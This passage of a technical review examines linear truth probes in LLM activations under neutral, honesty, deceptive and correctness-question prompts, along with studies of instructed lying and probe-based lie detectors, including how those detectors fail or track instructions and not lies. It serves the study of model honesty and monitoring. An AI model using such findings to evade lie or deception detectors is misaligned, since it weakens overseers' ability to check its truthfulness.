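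The truth signal is unlikely to reverse completely, since the models give nearly the same answers under both prompts. But a moderate change in its size or direction is quite possible, and the averages could miss it. Comparing the difference-of-means directions under the two prompts would reveal such a change, and Long and colleagues had all the activations needed to do this.

The cosine is also high partly because both prompts contain the same request for a verdict, and the features that respond to this request raise the cosine whatever else changes. The measure can evidently still detect a large change, since the cosine drops for the deceptive prompt, which contains nearly the same request.

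Jayabahu measured how far rewording a prompt moves a model's activations. In the secret-bit game, Llama-3.1-8B's system prompt included an instruction on how to treat rivals, in one of 15 wordings. In conversations with allies, where this instruction didn't apply, changing the wording still moved the final-token activation by an average of 7.5% of its length at layer 4 and 24% at layer 32. A small shift under an honesty instruction may therefore be only the effect of editing the prompt. In conversations with rivals, where the instruction did apply, the average at layer 32 was 36%. From layer 16 onwards, all 14 alternative wordings moved the activations further with rivals than with allies. Long and colleagues found the largest effect of deception at about that depth.

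### Probes trained under each prompt

The probes provide more direct evidence. Long and colleagues trained separate probes for each prompt and layer, using affirmative and negated statements. They used logistic regression and a polarity-aware probe from Bürger and colleagues, which is designed to detect truth in the same way whether or not a statement is negated. They trained the probes to predict the answer the model should give. Under the neutral prompt and the honesty instruction, that answer is whether the statement is true, so the two accuracies can be compared as measures of the truth signal.

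| Model and layer | Neutral prompt | Honesty instruction | Deceptive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 69.8% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 85.6% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 32 | 83.9% | 81.6% | 77.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 22 | 76.6% | 83.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 26 | 86.1% | 86.1% | 85.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 32 | 85.0% | 85.7% | 74.6% |

*Average accuracy of the polarity-aware probe, from Long and colleagues.*

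The Llama probe was less accurate under the honesty instruction than under the neutral prompt at every layer from 12 onwards, by at most 4.8 points. The Gemma probe was more accurate under the honesty instruction at every layer from 22 onwards except layer 26, but the gap was only about a point after layer 24. The logistic regression results don't settle whether the instruction helps, because their accuracy has a reported spread of four to seven points at many layers. If honesty instructions generally strengthened the truth signal, accuracy should have risen in both models.

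Plots of the activations suggest the same. When Long and colleagues plotted Llama's activations along the two directions in which they vary most, true and false city statements formed separate clusters under all three prompts. For CommonClaim and CounterFact, the clusters merged at layer 16 under every prompt. Differences in vocabulary and sentence structure probably account for most of the variation in those datasets, and the honesty instruction didn't make truth stand out against them.

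All of these probes were retrained. Long and colleagues don't report testing a probe trained on neutral-prompt activations on activations under the honesty instruction, nor do they report the angle between the two truth directions. Their results could look the same even if the honesty instruction had rotated the truth direction.

The deceptive prompt raises a further problem because the probe's target there is the wrong answer. Long and colleagues trained a new boundary for each prompt, which doesn't support their claim that a single boundary in the middle layers predicts the instructed answer under all three. They infer from that claim that the factual signal survives and later layers simply select the opposite word. Reversing the predictions of a probe that predicts the wrong answer does sort true statements from false ones, but the probe's accuracy doesn't establish that the activations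 represent the facts separately from the answer the model is about to give. Poulis and colleagues accordingly group this work with studies of whether a model's output is correct, rather than studies of whether the statement it reads is true.

### Does the instruction make the answers more accurate?

Long and colleagues also report how often each model's answer matched the facts.

| Model | Affirmative: neutral / honest / deceptive | Conjunctions: neutral / honest | CounterFact: neutral / honest |
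|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3 / 97.1 / 10.3 | 93.1 / 95.4 | 74.9 / 75.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 98.2 / 99.5 / 60.2 | 94.6 / 92.9 | 88.6 / 94.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.1 / 95.0 / 49.4 | 78.3 / 60.7 | 70.7 / 66.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.1 / 97.9 / 15.9 | 94.2 / 95.1 | 81.3 / 80.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 96.0 / 96.1 / 92.2 | 88.9 / 86.7 | 74.5 / 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6 / 97.1 / 78.6 | 93.9 / 94.7 | 63.2 / 62.6 |
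| Qwen2.5-14B | 94.0 / 93.6 / 59.8 | 90.0 / 89.7 | 67.3 / 67.3 |

*Percentage of answers that match the facts, from Long and colleagues.*

A few entries in the full results look like copying errors. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on CommonClaim under the neutral prompt is 93.85%, the same as the figure for conjunctions in that row and about 15 points higher than any other model's score on CommonClaim. If it were correct, the honesty instruction would have lowered this model's accuracy by 15.6 points. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-14B also have the same two figures for CommonClaim, 78.31% and 78.17%, so at least one model's pair is probably wrong.

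In the other 46 comparisons, the honesty instruction raised accuracy in 20 and lowered it in 26, and the change was under three points in 37. The largest gain was Llama-3.1-70B's on CounterFact, from 88.6% to 94.5%, and the largest loss was Gemma-2-2B's on conjunctions, from 78.3% to 60.7%. Gemma-2-2B did worse under the honesty instruction on all seven kinds of statement. The other six models had 20 gains and 19 losses, as one would expect if the instruction had no consistent effect. It is unclear why the instruction would harm the smallest model. Each prompt had only one wording, so the cause could be the wording as easily as the model's size.

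The instruction also did little where a model seemed unable to do the task. On disjunctions, Llama-3.1-8B and both Qwen models scored between 51% and 55% under the neutral prompt, close to guessing, and between 52% and 58% under the honesty instruction. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an honest model, which asserts what it believes, from a truthful one, which avoids asserting falsehoods. A model can therefore be honest and still wrong, which helps explain why asking for honesty made little difference on a task the models seemed unable to do.

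Zou and colleagues found that asking a model to be more truthful didn't improve its accuracy on TruthfulQA, where a model may recognise the right answer but tends to repeat a popular misconception. They did improve accuracy by adding vectors to the model's activations, based on the contrast between "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". The best of these methods raised the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat from 35.9% to 54.0%, but took more than three times as much computation as an ordinary answer. So the activations contained something that could improve the answers, but the instruction alone didn't get the model to use it.

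The deceptive prompt worked less reliably than the paper's summary suggests. Long and colleagues write that all the models readily reversed their answers, but under this prompt Mistral-7B still judged 92% of affirmative statements correctly, and Gemma-2-2B fell only to chance. The two models chosen for the study of activations deceived most consistently, but even Gemma-2-9B answered 44% of negated statements correctly when told to be deceptive. In these cases, the model's answer differed from the one it was told to give, so testing the probes on them alone would help show which of the two answers the probes track.

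### Earlier work with honest and lying prompts

Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023), in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, had already applied probes trained under one prompt to activations from another. They used the 80-layer LLaMA-2-70b-chat. They kept only statements that a smaller version of the model judged correctly with more than 85% confidence, so a wrong answer was more likely to reflect the instruction than a lack of knowledge.

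When told to lie about a false statement, the model tended to write a few words before "True", but when it answered "False", it usually did so immediately. Checking only the next word therefore overcounted "False" answers. Campbell and colleagues solved this by starting the reply themselves, for example with "Oh that's an easy one! The statement is definitely". With such openings, the best honest prompts gave over 95% correct answers and the best lying prompts often gave less than 5%.

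Campbell and colleagues trained probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step. Unlike the probes in the later study, these probes predicted whether the statement was true under both prompts. Up to about layer 23, many probes trained under one prompt also worked under the other, with accuracy as high as 90%, and the probes for the two prompts had similar directions. In later layers, the accuracy of many transferred probes fell, some to about 10%, and the directions became nearly opposite. They suggest that the lying model first estimates whether the statement is true and then reverses the result at around layers 19 to 23. They acknowledge that the reversed signal could instead represent an intention to lie or the word the model is about to produce.

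An intervention by Campbell and colleagues gives evidence that those layers matter. They saved the attention outputs from a run with the honest prompt and copied them into a run with the lying prompt, over the last 25 tokens. Copying layers 19 to 23 raised the share of correct answers from 2% to 63%. Copying only 46 selected heads from these layers, 0.9% of all the heads in the model, raised accuracy to 83% on scientific facts. Copying the same heads at the last token alone raised accuracy only from 4.4% to 8.8%. Much of the relevant processing must therefore happen at earlier tokens, which a probe that reads only the last token can't observe directly.

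These results don't isolate the effect of an honesty instruction, because the experiments had no neutral prompt. The honest condition in the main experiments was LLaMA-2's standard system prompt, which already describes the model as a "helpful, respectful and honest assistant". This may explain why Long and colleagues found so little difference between their neutral and honest prompts. Developers train chat models to answer honestly by default, so telling one to be honest may change little, while telling it to lie requires it to depart from that default.

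### A direction for honesty is not a truth direction

Some researchers use honesty instructions to build a probe. Zou and colleagues told a model to be honest or dishonest about true statements, and found a direction in its activations that identified the instruction in over 90% of held-out examples. They use this direction to detect lies, and present examples in which it responds to a lie the model wasn't told to tell. But every statement in the training data was true, so the direction wasn't learned from a contrast between true and false statements. An honesty instruction could therefore move the activations far along this direction without changing the truth signal.

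Even as a lie detector, such a direction is ambiguous, because an obedient model lies exactly when told to. Jayabahu calculates how often the labels "told to lie" and "lied" agree, in cases where the dishonest instruction calls for a lie and both instructions occur equally often:

γ = ½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_dishonest]

Here d is the share of answers that are lies under each instruction. In one of Campbell and colleagues' comparisons on scientific facts, the model was wrong 3.8% of the time under the honest prompt and 95.6% under the lying prompt. Counting every wrong answer as a lie gives γ = 0.96, so only 4% of the examples could help a probe distinguish lying from being told to lie.

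To separate instructions from lying completely, Jayabahu then instructed the model to be honest or dishonest and added a prewritten reply that didn't mention the secret bit and so couldn't be a lie about it. Probes still distinguished the two instructions, with an AUROC of at least 0.989 when the test conversations overlapped with the training ones and between 0.66 and 0.95 when both the conversations and the wordings were new. The same scores predicted the bit no better than chance.

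The problem extends beyond this game. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception. Several had been trained on data in which the system prompt alone predicts the label. Three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters answered questions both as ordinary assistants and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. The researchers then placed both the true and the false answers after the same character prompt, so that a probe couldn't succeed by recognising the prompt, and many of the probes failed.

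Further tests suggested that many of the probes had learned something that merely accompanies truth in their training data. In one test, the model had to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets, so a probe that tracked obedience would score the wrong answer higher. Other tests made false answers more likely than true ones, or gave a character a false private belief. All eight probes failed at least one test. This is a serious concern for honesty instructions, because a truthful answer to such an instruction is also an obedient one.

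### Varying the honesty wording

None of the 2026 studies discussed here measures the truth direction under several honesty instructions and matched neutral prompts, although two come close.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, created 34 pairs of honest and dishonest system prompts that word the contrast differently. One honest prompt tells the model that it is "designed to be fundamentally truthful", while another describes its role as providing accurate information. They also created 23 pairs based on a list of deception types and control behaviours. According to Jayabahu, the choice of prompt pair used for training accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC among about 2,000 probes tested on the same data. Wording therefore matters a great deal for probes built this way, but the honest and dishonest prompts change together from pair to pair, so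 the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the honest prompt. These probes also detect deception rather than whether a statement is true.

*Did you lie?* (2026) finds much less sensitivity to wording in a different kind of probe. After the model answers, the user asks "Did you lie in the last message" and the probe reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no reply. Two other versions ask whether the model was being honest or whether its answer was truthful. Across the models tested, median balanced accuracy, which gives lies and honest answers equal weight, was 0.82 for the original question and 0.79 for each of the others. The ranking of the three questions varied by model. However, the probe was retrained for each version, and the question came after the answer, so it couldn't have made the answer more honest.

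## When does asking whether a statement is correct make the signal more pronounced?

Asking whether a statement is correct has a much clearer effect on the truth signal than an instruction to be honest, at least in the models tested so far. Most of the evidence comes from *Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models*, in which Zhang, Yu and colleagues try to detect hallucinations (fluent but false text). Probes trained on one topic often fail on others, so the researchers put every statement inside a question about its correctness and trained the probe on the resulting activations. They tested this method, called PRISM, on two chat models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and LLaMA-2-13B-Chat.

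Asking whether a statement is correct strengthened the signal a lot for statements about cities, much less for statements about chemical elements, and hardly at all for "either … or" sentences. Poulis and colleagues also found that asking about correctness affects how well probes transfer between tasks in a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the effect isn't limited to Llama 2.

### Changes in the activations

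Zhang and colleagues used the six topics in Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and read the 7B model's activations at the last token in the final layer. For bare statements, the variance ratio averaged 0.0725, so about 7% of the variance lay along the truth direction. With the question "Does the statement … accurately reflect the truth?" the average was 0.1513, the highest of the ten wordings they tried. The mean over all ten was 0.122.

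Zhang and colleagues calculated the ratio within each topic, so differences between topics can't affect it. They report only the ratio, not the two variances behind it, so it could have doubled because the truth signal grew or because the activations carried less information about the particular city or animal.

The truth directions of different topics also became more alike. With a simpler question, "Is the above statement correct?", the mean cosine over the 15 pairs of topics rose from 0.46 to 0.79. (The averages in the paper are higher because they include each topic's cosine of 1 with itself.) Cities and inventions went from being the least similar pair for bare statements, with a cosine of 0.25, to the most similar with the question, at 0.85. Amplification leaves angles unchanged, so it can't explain the increase. However, these cosines only compare topics under the same prompt, so the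 directions found with the question could still differ from those for bare statements.

### Transfer between topics

Zhang and colleagues checked whether more similar directions made probes more useful by training each probe on one topic and testing it on the other five. They used a difference-of-means probe and the small neural network from Azaria and Mitchell's study.

| Test topic | Difference of means: bare → question | Neural probe: bare → question |
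|---|---|---|
| Cities | 56.9% → 90.6% | 67.0% → 89.4% |
| Companies | 56.5% → 79.1% | 62.6% → 82.8% |
| Inventions | 50.8% → 77.6% | 62.3% → 78.0% |
| Animals | 53.0% → 70.0% | 65.4% → 71.5% |
| Facts | 61.4% → 70.3% | 75.9% → 75.4% |
| Elements | 55.8% → 63.9% | 60.6% → 67.1% |
| Average | 55.7% → 75.2% | 65.6% → 77.4% |

*Accuracy on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, averaged over probes trained on the other topics, from Zhang and colleagues.*

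The 13B model gave similar results. Average accuracy rose from 54.6% to 78.9% for the difference-of-means probe and from 68.6% to 79.9% for the neural probe.

The difference-of-means figures may exaggerate the gain. Zhang and colleagues say this probe multiplies the activation by the truth direction, applies the function σ and rounds the result, but they do not mention centring the activations first. Without centring, a misplaced threshold could have held accuracy on bare statements near 50%. The paper gives no AUROC, which would show whether this happened. The neural probe's gain of about 12 points is therefore a safer estimate.

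Training a probe on bare statements from a single topic is also a hard test. Azaria and Mitchell trained on five topics at once and reached 83% accuracy in the middle layer of the base LLaMA2-7b model, without adding a correctness question. The two results aren't directly comparable, since one comes from a base model and the other from a chat model. But they suggest that a correctness question partly makes up for a lack of variety in the training data, and that it would help less when the data is varied.

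The gains also differed greatly between topics. On cities, the difference-of-means probe gained 34 points and the neural probe 22, compared with 8 and 6 on chemical elements. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that training data contained little about the rarer elements. If so, the small gains make sense, because asking a model to assess a statement doesn't supply facts it never learned.

The "facts" set, which contains general statements such as "The planet Jupiter has many moons," is the main exception. In both models, the neural probe did slightly worse on it when the question was added. Zhang and colleagues point out that the set's true and false statements already formed clearly separate clusters without the question, so there was little left to improve. This can't be the whole explanation, since the difference-of-means probe still gained 9 points on the 7B model and 16 on the 13B model.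 The set's mixture of subjects may also matter. Without the question, its truth direction was on average the closest to those of the other topics, so probes trained on those topics already had a better chance of working on it.

### Negated and combined statements

Zhang and colleagues then trained probes on affirmative statements only and tested them on the negated, conjoined and disjoined versions from Bürger and colleagues.

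| Test statements | Model | Difference of means: bare → question | Neural probe: bare → question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negations | 7B | 49.5% → 55.5% | 48.6% → 73.5% |
| Negations | 13B | 50.7% → 52.6% | 51.6% → 73.9% |
| Conjunctions | 7B | 49.4% → 80.9% | 52.0% → 75.3% |
| Conjunctions | 13B | 49.0% → 87.3% | 67.9% → 81.1% |
| Disjunctions | 7B | 50.1% → 55.8% | 50.3% → 53.3% |
| Disjunctions | 13B | 50.2% → 62.1% | 51.9% → 57.2% |

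*Accuracy of probes trained on affirmative statements, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Accuracy on conjunctions improved a great deal with both probes, while accuracy on negations improved much only with the neural probe. Asking whether a statement is correct may have left the general and polarity-sensitive directions about equally long, which would make the difference-of-means probe useless on negations. A misplaced threshold would give the same result, and we can't tell from accuracy which explanation is right. It is also unclear why the neural probe did so much better on negations, since it wasn't trained on negated statements either.

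Most of the probes stayed near chance on disjunctions, possibly because the models can't classify such sentences as true or false. Their activations would then contain no truth signal for a probe to detect. Long and colleagues found that several newer models, including Llama-3.1-8B, answer disjunctions at close to chance. But in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, probes trained on simple statements transferred to disjunctions in Llama-3.1-8B, although less well than to conjunctions on three of the topics. The failure in Llama 2 may therefore have more to do with those older models than with disjunctions in general.

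### Answers the model wrote itself

All the statements so far came from templates or datasets. Zhang and colleagues also had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat answer 790 questions from TruthfulQA, such as "Why do veins appear blue?", and tested whether probes could tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They labeled the answers using BLEURT, which automatically scores how closely a text matches a reference text. They trained the probes on the first fifth of the questions and tested them on the rest, which largely covered other categories.

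| Method | BLEURT threshold 0 | Threshold 0.25 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, no question | 0.565 | 0.556 | 0.528 |
| Difference of means, with question | 0.681 | 0.708 | 0.711 |
| Neural probe, no question | 0.639 | 0.660 | 0.665 |
| Neural probe, with question | 0.689 | 0.694 | 0.725 |

*AUROC for detecting the model's correct answers, from Zhang and colleagues.*

These scores are AUROCs, so a shift in the average activation can't explain the gain. The gain is modest for the neural probe, at 3 to 6 points. The labels are rough, since an answer can be right without resembling a reference answer, but both probes improved at all three BLEURT thresholds. Both also did better than SelfCheckGPT, which generates 20 more answers to each question, checks whether they agree, and scored between 0.594 and 0.636.

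Longer texts remain difficult for this kind of detector. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested several detectors that use internal states, including Azaria and Mitchell's network, on tasks such as question answering and summarisation. The detectors transferred poorly between tasks and datasets, apparently because they had learned cues specific to one task or dataset. Better transfer between sets of one-sentence statements doesn't show that asking about correctness would fix this.

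### Why a question would help

The question most likely makes the signal more pronounced by changing what the model has to predict next. After "Oranjestad is a city in Aruba." the next sentence might describe the town's harbour or history, so information about the subject is useful and the statement's truth may matter little. After "Is the above statement correct?", the model should predict yes or no, so the activation at that point has to encode a judgment of whether the statement is correct and needs less detail about Aruba.

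This would explain both changes that Zhang and colleagues measured. The judgment would account for more of the variance, and the truth directions of different topics would become more alike, because a yes about a city is much the same as a yes about an animal. Zhang and colleagues propose a similar explanation but don't test it by intervening on the activations.

Asking whether a statement is correct changes the model's activations well before it produces a word. Zhang and colleagues repeated the topic-transfer test at layer 16 of the 7B model's 32 layers. Without the question, the difference-of-means probe scored 51.7% and the neural probe 57.7%, both lower than in the final layer. With the question, they scored 79.2% and 79.4%. If the effect came only from the model choosing its next word in the last layer, it should be weaker at layer 16.

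The probes may still be detecting the model's verdict rather than the statement's truth, because the model may settle on its answer by the middle layers. The probes were more accurate than the model's own Yes/No answers, which suggests that they detected more than the chosen word. But a model biased towards Yes or No would also answer less accurately than a probe with its own threshold.

### Choosing a wording by its variance ratio

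PRISM includes a method for choosing a question. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten rewordings of their first question, measured the variance ratio under each, and used the one with the highest ratio. They then tested all ten with the difference-of-means probe. The table shows results for five of the ten.

| Question | Variance ratio | Accuracy on new topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0725 | 55.7% |
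| "Is … a valid statement?" | 0.0875 | 70.0% |
| "Could … be considered a factual statement?" | 0.1041 | 69.3% |
| "Is there accuracy in the claim …?" | 0.1165 | 77.5% |
| "Would you consider the statement … to be correct?" | 0.1312 | 76.8% |
| "Does the statement … accurately reflect the truth?" | 0.1513 | 75.2% |

*Results for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between the ratio and accuracy (p = 0.0055), but they include the bare statements as an eleventh point. That point has the lowest ratio and by far the lowest accuracy, which raises the correlation. Over the ten questions alone, the correlation is 0.56 (p is about 0.09), so the ratio accounts for roughly 31% of the variation in accuracy between questions. That figure is very uncertain because there are only ten questions.

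Asking any of these questions mattered much more than choosing the right one. On average, the questions raised probe accuracy by 17 points over bare statements, and the question with the highest ratio was only 2 points better than that average. "Is … a valid statement?" barely raised the ratio but improved accuracy by 14 points, so a probe can improve a lot without a much larger ratio.

The ratio was better at ruling out weak questions than at finding the best one. The two questions with the lowest ratios were also the two least accurate, but the most accurate question ranked only seventh by ratio. The test also has a small flaw. Zhang and colleagues chose the question by its average ratio over all six topics, so they used labels from the topics they later tested on. This can't have inflated the main result much, because the choice of question made so little difference.

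A question that works well on one model may not be best on another. In *Did you lie?*, for instance, the honest and truthful versions of the follow-up question worked better than the original on Qwen 3.5 4B but worse on DeepSeek-V3.2. Anyone using PRISM on a newer model should probably compare a few questions on labelled data from that model instead of reusing the one chosen for Llama 2.

### Is it the question about truth that helps?

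Zhang and colleagues had no control prompt, so some of their gain could come from adding the same words to every statement, whatever the words mean.

Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, included the missing control, though in a different setting. They turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations ending in a true or false assistant message. The researchers wrote these messages in advance, so the model didn't generate the false ones itself. They also made longer versions in which unrelated small talk followed the message. They trained linear probes on the last-token activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct, and always tested them on a topic absent from the probes' training data.

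Probes trained on single statements worked quite well on the short conversations but very poorly on the longer ones. Probes trained on short conversations also worked very poorly on the longer ones. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens had centred the activations separately for each format and topic, so a simple shift in the activations can't explain the failure. They suspected that the small talk drew the model's attention away from the earlier message.

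They then ended every conversation, short or long, with a fixed phrase asking the model to check the conversation for truth and lies. With this phrase, probes trained on the short conversations transferred much better to the longer ones, for all three conversation formats and both models. Transfer between some of the short formats got slightly worse, which is understandable because those conversations already ended with the message that the probe had to classify.

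As a control, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens replaced the phrase about truth with a request to count the letters in the conversation. The phrase about truth always did better, so its meaning mattered. But the letter-counting request also did better than no phrase at all, and they conclude that giving every prompt the same ending helps in itself. Some of the control's benefit could also come from the model having to look back at the earlier messages to count their letters.

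The same two effects are probably present in PRISM, in unknown proportions. A standard ending should matter less there because the bare statements were already short and similar in form, with no small talk between the claim and the final token. Measuring how much of the 12-point gain the standard ending explains would require a control question on the same statements.

### Model size and training

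Truth is somewhat easier to read in larger models, but the question doesn't clearly help more or less as models grow. For the neural probe, it added 12 points of accuracy on the 7B model and 11 on the 13B model. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) also reports higher accuracy in larger models, with a method that uses vectors the model's own layers add to the residual stream instead of training a probe. Accuracy rose from 66.0% on Llama-2-7B-Chat to 70.2% on the 13B version, and from 70.3% on Gemma-2-2B to 78.4% on Gemma-2-9B.

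Less is known about when the truth signal appears in training. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false statements near other false ones. In a collection of news articles, they found that two events from the same article were both certain not to have happened about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects an early falsehood can therefore predict the rest of the text better.

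They built a small artificial version of this situation. Each training text gives a subject x and its attribute y, then a second subject and attribute, as in "France, Paris, Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are right, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first pair to decide whether to rely on its memory for the second. If there are very many possible attributes, this reduces its average prediction error on the second attribute by

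H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ) bits.

The reduction is one bit when half the texts are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even 0.08 bits was enough for a one-layer model to learn a linear truth signal. The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of training text, but the truth signal emerged abruptly at around 7,500 batches.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how such a model can compute truth. In a simplified version, the layer adds this vector after reading the first pair:

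ζ = −α₁e_x + α₂e_{g⁻¹(y)} + β₁u_{g(x)} − β₂u_y

Here e and u are the vectors for a word as input and as output, g(x) is the right attribute for x, g⁻¹(y) is the subject y really belongs to, and the α and β values are positive. If the statement is true, then g(x) = y and g⁻¹(y) = x, so the terms partly cancel and the vector is shorter than for a false statement, where nothing cancels. The model then rescales each activation to a standard length. This makes the remaining parts of the activation larger after a true statement than after a false one, and a linear probe can detect the difference.

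Real models develop the signal more gradually. Ravfogel and colleagues examined Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published copies from throughout its training. They gave it four statements at a time, the first three either all true or all false, and trained a probe to distinguish the two cases.

| Training step | Facts memorised | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.47 |
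| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 20,000 | 66% | 0.75 |
| 60,000 | 77% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

*Selected results for Pythia-6.9B, from Ravfogel and colleagues.*

The untrained model should score near 0.5, so its 0.38 suggests that these figures have errors of about 0.1, much smaller than the overall rise. Truth became readable while the model was still memorising facts, whereas in the artificial case this happened long after memorisation. Ravfogel and colleagues also found no sign that rescaling produces the signal in Pythia, where it builds up over many layers. Their mechanism can therefore produce a truth signal, but it is probably not how the signal arises in large models.

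The broader idea fits the results with correctness questions better than the detailed mechanism. In both cases, what comes next depends on whether an earlier statement was true, and the model can use that dependence only if it has learned the fact. This would explain why the question helped so much more with cities than with chemical elements. But Ravfogel and colleagues studied statements followed by other statements rather than questions. One could test the idea directly by adding a correctness question to the same statements at each stage of Pythia's training and checking whether the question helps more as the model memorises more facts.

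## Is it still the same truth direction once the question is added?

The answer depends on where in the prompt the probe reads. Just before the model answers a correctness question, the truth direction is nearly perpendicular to the one learned from bare statements. When the question comes first and the probe reads at the end of the statement, the direction barely changes. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi report both findings in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, for which they trained separate probes for nine tasks, five prompts and every layer of the model.

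### The nine tasks and five prompts

Poulis and colleagues used two Llama and two Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. Their most detailed results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The tasks cover single facts, counting, and arithmetic with one to three steps.

| Task | Example | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Paris is in France. | 1,594 |
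| Negated cities | The city of Boston is not in Australia. | 1,594 |
| Joined cities | Two city statements joined by "and" | 1,594 |
| Counting over two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Munich, Dortmund. | 2,000 |
| Counting over five cities | The same, with a list of five | 2,000 |
| Two counts over six cities | The same, with a count for each of two countries | 2,000 |
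| One-step arithmetic | 37 + 15 = 52 | 1,000 |
| Two-step arithmetic | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | 1,000 |
| Three-step arithmetic | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | 1,000 |

In the false arithmetic statements, the result is off by at most 10, so a rough estimate of the answer is often not enough to reject them.

One of the five prompts is the bare statement. The other four put a question before the statement and "Answer:" after it. Two of the questions are "Is the following correct?" and "Is the following statement TRUE or FALSE?" The other two are about whether the model can evaluate the truthfulness of a statement or the correctness of an arithmetic expression. The probes are logistic regressions on the centred activations of the last token, which is the full stop for a bare statement and the colon after "Answer" for the other prompts.

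### Simple facts become readable early and arithmetic late

Truth becomes readable in much later layers for arithmetic than for simple facts, probably because the model has to work out a sum but can recall which country a city is in. Any comparison of prompts therefore has to cover many layers.

In the early layers, the polarity-sensitive direction that Bürger and colleagues described outweighs the general truth direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a probe there might be detecting the model's representation of a close association between two things, such as Beijing and China. That association goes with truth in "Beijing is in China" and with falsehood in "Beijing is not in China".

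The balance between the general direction t_G and the polarity-sensitive direction t_P also sets the angle between the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements. If t_G and t_P are at right angles, the cosine of that angle is

(|t_G|² − |t_P|²) / (|t_G|² + |t_P|²).

The shares of variance that Poulis and colleagues measured in the 8B model give a cosine of roughly −0.6 at layer 7, 0 at layer 12 and a positive value by layer 16. Marks and Tegmark had already seen the same sequence in plots of LLaMA-2-13B's activations. The direction that separated true from false city statements was opposite to the one for their negations in early layers, then at right angles to it, and finally aligned with it.

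The truth direction changes a good deal within a single run of the model, even when the prompt stays the same. Adding a question could therefore seem to change the direction when it only makes the model reach a given stage of that change earlier or later.

### How far the direction turns

For simple facts, the cosine between the bare-statement direction and the direction under any of the four questions was low, and close to zero in most layers. The directions under the four questions had high cosines with one another, despite the questions' different wordings. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the model encodes truth differently when it only reads a statement than when it is prompted to evaluate one.

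Poorly trained probes are unlikely to explain the low cosines. Each city probe had 1,116 training statements and 4,096 weights, so many different directions would have separated the training data perfectly, and two probes could have differed by chance. But the probes for the four questions had the same problem and still pointed in similar directions.

A cosine near zero is less drastic than it sounds. Poulis and colleagues report the ordinary cosine rather than the covariance-weighted one, and the difference matters when activations vary much in only a few dimensions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* estimates that the activations it studied in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model effectively occupy fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. It also shows that several directions at right angles to each other can carry information about truth. The researchers trained a probe on several kinds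 of truth together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what was left, and repeated this. The first five directions all classified statements well across every kind of truth in the training data. Adding a question could therefore change which of several usable directions a probe picks out without creating a new one.

### What happens to a frozen probe

As a more direct test, Poulis and colleagues took probes trained on bare statements and ran them unchanged on activations from the "Is the following correct?" prompt. On plain and negated city statements, the probes did badly in a few layers and then recovered. On arithmetic, their performance dropped a lot in the layers where the truth of bare arithmetic statements first becomes readable, and less in later layers. It dropped similarly on most of the harder factual tasks.

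The recovery on city statements is evidence against a complete change of direction, because a frozen probe would stay at chance if the old direction had no useful overlap with the new one. A small overlap can be enough when the two classes are far apart. Suppose the averages for true and false statements are 6 standard deviations apart along the new direction, and the old direction has a cosine of 0.3 with it. If the spread along the old direction is also 1, the separation along it is 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, which gives the frozen probe an AUROC of Φ(1.8/√2), or 0.90. If the averages were only 2 standard deviations apart, the same overlap would give 0.66. These numbers are assumed, but they show why a frozen probe could still work on easy facts and fail where true and false statements are harder to separate.

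The drop on arithmetic may come from a delayed truth signal rather than rotation. With the question in the prompt, the truth of arithmetic statements becomes readable at a later layer, even for a retrained probe. The layers where the frozen probe fails therefore contain little signal at "Answer:" for any probe to find. One plausible reason is that the model first checks the sum at the end of the statement and then needs further layers to carry the result to the last token. The gap narrows in the later layers, where the signal appears, which fits this explanation.

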